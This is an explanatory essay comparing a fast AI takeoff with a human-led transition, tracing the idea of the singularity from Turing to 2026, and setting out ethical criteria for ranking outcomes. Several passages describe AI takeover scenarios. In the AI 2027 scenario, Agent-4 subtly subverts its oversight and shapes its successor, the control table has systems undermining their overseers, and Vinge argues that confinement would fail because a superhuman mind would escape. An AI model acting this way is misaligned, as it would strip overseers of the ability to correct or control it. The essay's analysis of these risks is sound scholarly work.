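# Would a fast AI takeoff be worse for humanity than a human-led transition? The question and the debate over the singularity

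## What is being compared: fast takeoff and human-led transition

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical transition in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, because AI systems do the research that improves them. People debate whether this will happen and whether it would be worse for humanity than a human-led transition, in which people set the pace and direction. These questions are separate, so someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely may still think it would be disastrous.

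Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions differ in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The expert surveys it reviews use a stricter definition, under which machines must outperform humans at every task.

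A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The prospect of one makes it more important to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its designers or humanity intend. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can pick up aims that nobody chose. People can usually correct a weak system when this happens, but they may be unable to correct one that outthinks them.

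In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. If this loop runs fast enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. Whether this means the loop has started depends on the definition used. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses a definition that requires systems to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models, which current systems plausibly do. The study loosened this for its interviews from a stricter definition, which requires a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

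The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula for this mechanism, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. With recursive self-improvement, each gain in intelligence adds to that effort. Much of the dispute over intelligence explosions concerns whether the difficulty rises faster than the effort.

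### Rival definitions of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and its speed can be described by how long it lasts. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In a talk, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) similarly distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and might leave people disagreeing about when it began and ended, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, a fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one lasts years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by theirs.

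Their boundary suits a question about human control because governments and research communities can do a lot in several years but very little in several weeks. From here on, "fast" and "slow" refer to this boundary unless otherwise qualified.

Defining takeoff speed by calendar time also requires a start point and an end point. For the end point, Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer either AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. These could be far apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They note that the framing of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which is too little to explain most of the 69-year gap.

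More recent work tends to choose milestones inside AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the interval between a system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this interval lasts 18 months, a figure taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Eighteen months doesn't fit neatly under "months" or "years", so the number and its milestones matter more than the label.

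Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses economic output instead, which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in a note for AI Impacts, a research group. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Output grows by about 19 percent a year if it doubles in four years, and by 100 percent if it doubles in one. At a more familiar 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years. The test is therefore whether the world passes through a stage of extraordinary growth on the way to explosive growth. When Kokotajlo applied the rule to estimates of world output since prehistory, he found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC.

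A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can still be alarmingly quick, since the four-year doubling and the one-year doubling could together take five years. Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones exist, and he has described slow takeoff as the view that AI will have a larger impact sooner. Largely for this reason, the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* leans towards "long duration" and "short duration" as better names.

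A takeoff can take years and still be fast by Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how AI could improve steadily but start from such a small economic base that it hardly affects world output until it is close to dominating it. For example, assume that AI can fully substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output grows fivefold every year. Human-level AI appears with an output of 0.064 units. Four years later it produces 40 units, and world output has risen only from 100 to 140. In the fifth year AI output reaches 200, and world output reaches 300. World output has more than doubled in one year without first doubling over four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. It is still slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition if superintelligence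 arrives at the end of those five years.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. A reply to the post repeats the calculation for AI output that triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. By then, world output has almost doubled in four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. According to the reply, different ways of measuring output could give different answers, depending mainly on how much value they assign to AI research relative to other mental work.

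A more basic objection to the economic test is that the important events might never appear in the figures. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He would call this fast under Christiano's definition only if converting the solar system within days counted as a doubling of output. Kokotajlo likewise argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before economic growth accelerates. Even if Yudkowsky's forecast is wrong, a measure that might change only after people have lost control is a poor guide to how long they had to act.

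A takeoff can also be both smooth and fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, forecast one with no sudden leap. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on the forecast, compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

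### When takeoff starts, how fast it goes, and who decides

Complaints that AI is "moving too fast" often confuse when takeoff begins with how long it lasts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, distinguished the two in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He set "timelines", the time until AGI, against takeoff speed in a two-by-two matrix, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. His reasons were that an early start seemed easier to coordinate around and more likely to lead to a slower takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case in detail and reports that it proved stronger than expected. The claim may be wrong, but it is coherent, because an early takeoff can still be slow. A ten-year halt to AI research followed by a three-week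 takeoff would delay the transition without slowing it.

Who decides the pace of AI development is a separate question from how fast it is. A government that orders a crash programme has chosen speed. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into making systems more capable and 5 percent into making them safer. It can slow down by cutting the share for capability, or it can pause capability research altogether while safety work continues. A laboratory that could do either but chooses not to is still in charge of its pace. Once its systems can evade its controls, it no longer really has these options.

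### Three meanings of "human-led"

The phrase "human-led transition" covers at least three different proposals, and evidence for one of them may have little bearing on the others.

One is paced research, in which people direct AI development and keep it slow enough to understand each system before building the next. This nearly implies a slow takeoff, because people need time to run tests, read the results and argue about them. It also requires some way to hold back competitors who would rather go faster.

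Another is enhancement, in which people become superintelligent before machines do, or alongside them. The routes include intelligence amplification, which raises human intelligence through biology, devices or close work with computers, and whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Vinge favoured amplification because it might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway. He conceded that it "might not slow the transition", but hoped for some thoughtful control over it. Enhancement can therefore be both human-led and fast, especially if an emulation ran many times faster than a living brain.

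How far enhanced people would represent everyone else is also debatable. Vinge reported that his friend Mike Gannis feared amplifying human intelligence because human brains have inherited aggression from their evolution, whereas machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point and suggested public research and widely available enhancement as partial remedies, which would at least prevent a few enhanced people from leaving the rest behind.

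The remaining proposal is that people keep final authority. AI does most of the work, while people set the aims, approve the important steps and keep the power to stop it. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues was written this way on a small scale, with language models doing the primary drafting and human researchers directing, checking and revising it. A draft report can wait until reviewers have checked it, but AI systems that produce a year's worth of research every few weeks would put much more strain on the arrangement, and people might go on approving work that they could no longer judge. People could in principle keep final authority during a fast takeoff, but its value depends on whether they can reliably check what they approve.

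### Speed against control

People can lead a fast transition and can lose control of a slow one, so speed and control should be on separate axes. The table gives one case for each combination.

| | People decide | Decisions slip from human hands |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (months or less) | A single team builds the first transformative AI and directs everything that follows | AI systems undermine their overseers and shape their own successors |
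| Slow takeoff (years or decades) | Many researchers amplify human intelligence and keep pace with AI as it improves | Cheap AI takes over most work, and the need for people shrinks year by year |

Asking whether a fast takeoff would be worse than a human-led transition usually means comparing the top right of this table with the bottom left. Those cases differ in both time and control, so if the slow, human-led case turns out better, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which one made the difference.

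*AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, describes a fast takeoff in which people lose control. AI systems reach the level of a superhuman programmer, then of an AI researcher, then of superintelligence, all within months of one another. One of them, Agent-4, begins to subtly subvert its oversight while preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. The forecasters present the scenario as exploratory and say its dates are highly uncertain.

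A fast takeoff could also happen under human direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that whoever has the first such AI would control the whole process and could do everything right without first lobbying governments. This assumes that the AI obeys. It also leaves everyone outside the team dependent on the team's good will. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists the erosion of checks on power within and between states and companies among the extreme risks, alongside loss of control to the AI. Very few people would be making the decisions, and if they seized power, the transition would still count as human-led.

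In a slow takeoff, people can lose control without any comparable moment of decision. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes how, as AI approaches human ability at most tasks and competes on price, employers need people only where being biological is an advantage and for the few tasks that AI has not mastered. Each replacement may be sensible for the firm or ministry that makes it. Over years, the replacements could add up to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture that nobody chose, even though people had plenty of time to notice.

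## How the idea of the singularity developed, from the 1950s to 2026

In discussions of technology, "the singularity" usually means a point at which change becomes too fast for humans to control or predict. Futurists borrowed the word from mathematics, where a quantity that grows to infinity in finite time has a singularity at that moment. Since the 1950s they have used it for at least three ideas, and they have disagreed about whether the singularity would be good or bad for humanity. Two of the people who did most to develop the idea, I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky, first hoped for it and later feared it.

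### Turing, von Neumann and Good

Before anyone called it a singularity, Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, expected machines to overtake people. In 1951 he predicted that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. According to the article *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. His comparison of the outcome to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, and his talk of machines superseding people in a radio broadcast both suggest that the prospect made him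 uneasy.

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In this passage, Ulam gave no date for the singularity, proposed no mechanism beyond acceleration itself and didn't mention intelligent machines. He also didn't say whether the change would be welcome or make clear which of the two men chose the word, although later writers usually credit von Neumann.

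Ulam and von Neumann may have meant "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, which resembles a breakdown of prediction more than runaway growth.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the mechanism that most later writers use. Muehlhauser's timeline dates his first version to 1959, but the famous version is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an "ultraintelligent machine", which later writers call a superintelligence, could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not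 that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good proposed valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

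His best-known sentence also contains a condition. People would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This safeguard is strange because people would learn how to control the machine only from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before they knew how to make it so. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often leave out both the condition and the opening claim about survival.

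Good seems to have stopped believing that people would meet the condition. In 1998 he wrote a third-person biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. According to Barrat, who received a copy from Good's assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in the paper's opening claim should be replaced with "extinction". He now suspected that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. His reason was this competition, rather than a change in his view of the explosion or its speed. He never read the note out at the ceremony, and a single unpublished page is weak evidence of a settled view.

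### Solomonoff and Moravec

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned Good's verbal argument into equations. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, places him at the start of a little-known literature in which computer scientists calculated how an explosion might unfold. In Solomonoff's model, AI workers speed up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, and the faster chips then let AI do more work.

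A loop of this kind can produce a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. If the first doubling of AI capability takes four years, the second two, the third one, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor that the model leaves out must break the pattern before the eight years end.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, built similar models and was much more willing to predict what would come afterwards. He was already writing about thinking machines that improve themselves in 1977. In *Mind Children* (1988), he forecast human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010. He expected that machines would later far surpass people, that human minds would move into robot bodies, and that the machines would leave humanity behind and spread into space. In 1998 he pushed his forecast for human-level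 AI back to 2040 and predicted intelligence far beyond ours for 2050.

Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's descendants, so he did not regard this as a defeat. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the same comparison in 1994 when he wrote that robots would inherit the Earth. The argument is that if parents are content to leave the world to their children, people should be content to leave it to their "mind children". The analogy holds only if the machines would inherit something worth passing on, and it offers little to people still alive when the machines inherit the world.

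### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its name. In a 1983 magazine article, he compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and ten years later he presented a full essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves; a large network might "wake up" together with its users; people and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

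Three of these routes depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. Vinge concluded from this trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. A friend had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's argument for a runaway compares three ways of solving problems. In natural selection, a design is tested by whether animals live or die. People can try out a plan in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run such simulations faster still and could use them to create even more capable minds in even less time. Vinge thought the resulting world would differ from ours as much as people differ from other animals.

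This is why he also claimed that people cannot predict what lies beyond the singularity. He had noticed the problem as a novelist, because an author cannot work out a plot that depends on minds greater than the author's own. Science-fiction writers used to set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but those who thought carefully about superhuman intelligence found "an opaque wall across the future" only decades away.

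Vinge criticised Good for ignoring the most disturbing consequences of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that confinement would work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have plenty of time to find a way out. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. He thought competition would defeat any ban too, since every advance in automation gives its maker an economic or military advantage.

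Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, and he thought that even this might not be the most frightening outcome. A superhuman system might contain humanlike minds as components, each fixed on a single task. At the other extreme, people might become their own successors and live as long as the universe. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to judge by our ideas of good and evil. He still thought that people could influence how it began, as the person who sets off an avalanche has some choice about where to push.

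By 2005 Vinge was judging the singularity largely by its speed. In a talk that year he said there were many reasons for hope if the transition took years, but he found it very difficult to be optimistic about one that took hours, which he called a "Very Bad Thing". He said such a fast transition would be more like a natural disaster than a social change, and might come as the chaotic climax of an arms race. This was an early version of the claim that a fast takeoff would be worse, and Vinge had previously considered a fast takeoff likely. In a discussion on a futurist mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he had ranked the possible outcomes by probability. He put a "very hard takeoff" spread across many small connected devices first, and no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

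### Kurzweil's curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that progress compounds because the products of one stage of technology help to build the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Pressure then builds to find a replacement, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Joined together, the S-curves look like a single exponential.

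Kurzweil used this curve to set dates. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and $1,000 of hardware by around 2020. He expected brain scanning to help researchers work out the software, and machines to reach human level by 2029. He put the singularity in 2045, when he expected machine computation to be about a billion times that of all the human brains of his day. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the 2029 and 2045 dates.

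Kurzweil expected the outcome to be very good. People would merge with their machines by gradually adding artificial parts to their brains, and tiny robots in the body would fight disease and slow ageing. Because people would be part of the new intelligence, the civilisation would still be human. He also recognised the dangers of engineered viruses, self-copying robots and uncontrolled AI, and wanted more investment in defences. His main protection against dangerous AI was to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance in society, because he thought machines embedded in society would reflect its values. This is much weaker than a method of alignment, since a system can learn a lot about human values without adopting them as its own aims.

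Critics mostly disputed Kurzweil's exponential curve. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth levels off. If computing follows an S-curve, it will have only about another hundredfold increase left at the point where Kurzweil expects it to explode. The neuroscientist David Linden accepted that data about the brain might grow exponentially but thought that understanding grows only linearly, as happened in genetics when sequencing became cheap. Kurzweil can answer Modis by pointing to the succession of technologies that took over as older ones slowed down. He has no comparable record to use against Linden's argument, because a chart of computing power does not measure how well anyone understands minds.

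An exponential curve also has no singular point. It grows by the same proportion every year, and the position of the "knee" where it appears to shoot upwards depends on the chart's scale. Kurzweil thought that computing grows even faster, as a "double" exponential, but Ord shows that such growth never reaches infinity in finite time either. Kurzweil said that his singularity is not literally infinite. His date of 2045 is when a smooth curve passes a very high threshold that he chose.

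### Three ideas with one name

By 2005 the word "singularity" covered three claims. The first is that technological change accelerates along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. The second is that people cannot foresee events after the arrival of minds greater than their own. The third is Good's claim of an intelligence explosion, a sudden rise in intelligence.

In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that these ideas, which writers often present as parts of a single theory, contradict one another. Someone who believes in accelerating change can name the year 2045 and describe life afterwards, but if there is a strict limit to prediction, such descriptions are worthless. An intelligence explosion is also hard to combine with a steady curve, because the curve records what engineers achieved with human brains. If engineers become more intelligent every year, there is no reason for progress to stay on the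 same curve.

A strict limit to prediction would also undermine most warnings about an intelligence explosion, because saying that a superintelligence would probably resist correction is itself a prediction about a mind greater than a human one. In the mailing-list discussion, the computer scientist Hal Finney suggested a weaker limit. People sometimes say that we would understand superhuman minds as little as insects understand us, and Finney replied that a butterfly understands nothing about people but still does well to treat them as large animals and fly away. He concluded that we might foresee a few simple things about such minds without being able to follow their thoughts. We can compare transitions only if the weaker limit is the right one, since under the strict one nobody could say whether a fast takeoff would be worse than anything else.

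The shared name caused trouble in the same discussion. The economist Robin Hanson tried to get everyone to debate Vinge's version of the claim, but they kept returning to their own. He complained that many people "see big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge then restated his position as two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson gave up, saying that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to big changes once there are superhumans. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that in one sense the singularity had already happened, because markets and large companies build things, such as a Boeing 747, that no individual can fully understand.

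Hanson objected more specifically to accelerating change, arguing that the historical record doesn't fit the idea that progress depends on the speed of the processors that do the thinking. Growth sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers became vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to contribute much, and that their effect might appear only above some threshold.

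### The Singularity Institute changes course

Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, began as an enthusiast. His *The Singularitarian Principles*, written in 2000, described the singularity as a possible and beneficial event that its supporters should work to bring about. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten it. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a friendly one.

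Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, but he no longer assumed that intelligence brings good will, so speed became a reason for alarm. If a superintelligence would be kind, each year of delay means losing people it could have saved, but hurrying is reckless if its aims depend on careful work that nobody has yet done.

The movement's optimists carried on separately. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, which taught executives and students to apply fast-improving technologies to social problems. For several years, an institute whose staff feared the singularity also had the word in its name.

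### The charge of religion

Critics have long said that the singularity is a religious idea presented in technical terms. The novelist Ken MacLeod called it "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and thought it distracted engineers from real problems such as poverty and climate change. The philosopher John Gray compared it to apocalyptic myths in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world.

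These critics can find plenty of support in the texts. Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God, and that leaving our biological origins behind is a spiritual undertaking. Vinge ended his 1993 essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has grown beyond our comprehension. In 2005 he joked that the singularity was "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

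Kurzweil replies that his forecasts rest on data. Computing has improved exponentially for a long time, and he says his critics go wrong by picturing progress as a straight line. Yudkowsky's *Principles* likewise insisted that the singularity would be secular and would depend on human work. These replies only partly meet the objection. Good data on chips do not support a belief in immortality, and the promises about life after 2045 are the part that most resembles a religion.

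Still, a belief can resemble a myth and be true. The resemblance is a reason to suspect wishful thinking, particularly when a forecaster expects the singularity to come in time to save him from death. That suspicion applies less to Good in 1998 or to Yudkowsky after he changed his mind, since neither was predicting anything he wanted. Critics who call their fears apocalyptic are right about the tone, but they still have to show where the argument goes wrong.

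### How the word faded and returned

In the early 2010s, researchers who studied the risks of advanced AI seem to have moved away from the word "singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing in the middle of this change, treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events. The Singularity Institute's annual Singularity Summit ended in 2012, and the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The narrower terms "takeoff", "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement" had an advantage for researchers, because each refers to something that one can accept or deny separately. In 2026, Ord still avoids the broader use of "singularity". He notes that futurists often say it with "an almost mystical undertone", and he keeps the word for a curve that goes to infinity.

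The heads of AI companies revived the idea of the singularity. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that AI had already passed the "event horizon" and that takeoff had begun. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. A traveller could cross the horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing, so the image suits a change that is irreversible but undramatic. In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", but described it as continuous exponential growth with no decisive tipping point. Elon Musk made a similar claim that month.

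Others chose different starting dates. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, announced in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun in 2026, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only in its "foothills". Their disagreement suggests that the term has no agreed definition. Altman's version is closest to Kurzweil's accelerating change. It leaves out the sudden runaway and loss of human control that frightened Vinge, and Good in his later years.

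In 2026, those fears returned under Good's original term, "intelligence explosion." As AI companies talked more about having AI systems design their successors, researchers published a series of warnings, among them *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Ord writes that the companies both hope for and fear such an acceleration. He suggests that the danger might justify legal restrictions, including limits on how much AI capability may grow in a month. That year, some people used "singularity" for a gentle change already under way, while others used "intelligence explosion" for a dangerous one that governments might still prevent.

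### How the dated forecasts have fared

The table lists the main forecasts that gave dates. Good's forecast was probabilistic, so the fact that the machine did not appear counts against it but does not strictly disprove it.

| Author | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control, if they ever do | Within about 1,000 years | Open |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
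| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040 and 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Apart from Turing, these authors placed the event about 20 to 40 years ahead, whenever they were writing. A date that close is exciting, but the forecaster won't have to answer for it for a long time. As his first date approached, Moravec postponed it by thirty years. Kurzweil deserves some credit for repeating his 2029 forecast when it was only five years away.

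Vinge pointed out a weakness in forecasts based on hardware, including his own. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Even if the hardware estimate is right, someone still has to develop the software.

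Vinge's window has four years left. People may not agree on whether he was right, because one of his four routes involves people working closely with computers, and an enthusiast could say that such teams already think at a superhuman level. He was clearer about what failure would look like. If the singularity was not going to happen, he wrote, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvements require.

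## The criteria for calling one transition worse than another

People can agree on all the facts about a transition and still disagree about whether it went badly. Vinge and Moravec both expected machines to overtake humanity, but Vinge feared it far more. Writers in this debate use at least eight criteria: human survival, the welfare of people now alive, the total value of the long-run future, how good that future is if humanity survives, the distribution of power, consent, self-determination, and reversibility. These criteria can conflict, so the ranking of a takeoff may change from best to worst depending on which one is used.

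### Survival and the people now alive

The least controversial criterion is how likely humanity is to survive the transition, since people with very different values can agree that this matters. But it sets a low bar, because a world in which everyone lives in permanent servitude would pass. There are even a few arguments that extinction could be desirable. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed two of them in an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, one based on concern for animals and the other on negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. He still thinks extinction would be very bad.

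One criterion is the welfare of people now alive, meaning how long and how well they live. It fits the person-affecting view, on which only effects on particular people count. That view leaves out most people who don't yet exist, because almost any large decision changes who has children with whom, and when. Most future people would therefore not have existed if the decision had gone the other way, so it hasn't made them worse off.

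Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out what this view implies. If nobody now alive will live to see humanity spread into space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom considered this a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority.

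His answer changes if there is even a 1 percent chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit, perhaps because a singularity or a medical breakthrough halts ageing. They might gain billions of years of life, so they would have a great deal to lose from both extinction and delay. Someone who holds the person-affecting view then has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait. Bostrom turned this trade-off into a numerical model in 2026.

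Counting only years of healthy life leaves out much of what living people want. Parents want their children to have good lives, and many people want humanity to continue after them. A generation that ignored these wishes might risk humanity's future for a small chance of its own immortality. Defenders of the criterion can include these wishes in the calculation, but then the answer depends on how strongly people hold them. Governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, which may suggest that the wishes are weak.

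### The long-run future and "Astronomical Waste"

On the impersonal view, the total value of the future matters, regardless of who lives in it. Bostrom began by calculating how many potential lives a delay would lose. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars, that each could power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The stars would then support 10<sup>38</sup> human lives at a time, so each century of delay loses about that many, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> every second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

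Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. A delay loses a few years out of billions, whereas an existential catastrophe, which destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of them. Suppose that the stars remain usable for a billion years. One percent of that is ten million years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about that length. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million". According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use his phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, although he coined it for the loss from expanding late.

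The calculation shows how much delay a given gain in safety would justify, but not whether a slower takeoff would be safer. If waiting added more risk from nuclear crises or engineered pandemics than it removed from AI, the same reasoning would favour speed.

The most serious objection is that nearly all the value belongs to people who may never exist and, if they don't, won't miss it. The result also depends on giving a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Bostrom thought his view of the waste could accommodate some discounting of the future. But at a constant rate of just 1 percent a year, if survival is already likely, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth little more than one year of delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because it makes people matter less merely for living later.

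### Surviving and flourishing

A future can avoid catastrophe and still be disappointing, so *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) defines two quantities. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

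*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of an 80 percent chance of survival and a future that, if humanity survives, would be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80 percent, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If the chance of survival were 95 percent and the future only 5 percent as good as it could be, the second gain would be 361 times the first.

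These ratios measure the room for improvement, which may be very different from how much anyone can achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that the two goals are of similar priority. The 10 percent figure is also hard to check, because it compares the expected future with a best future that, by his own account, we know almost nothing about.

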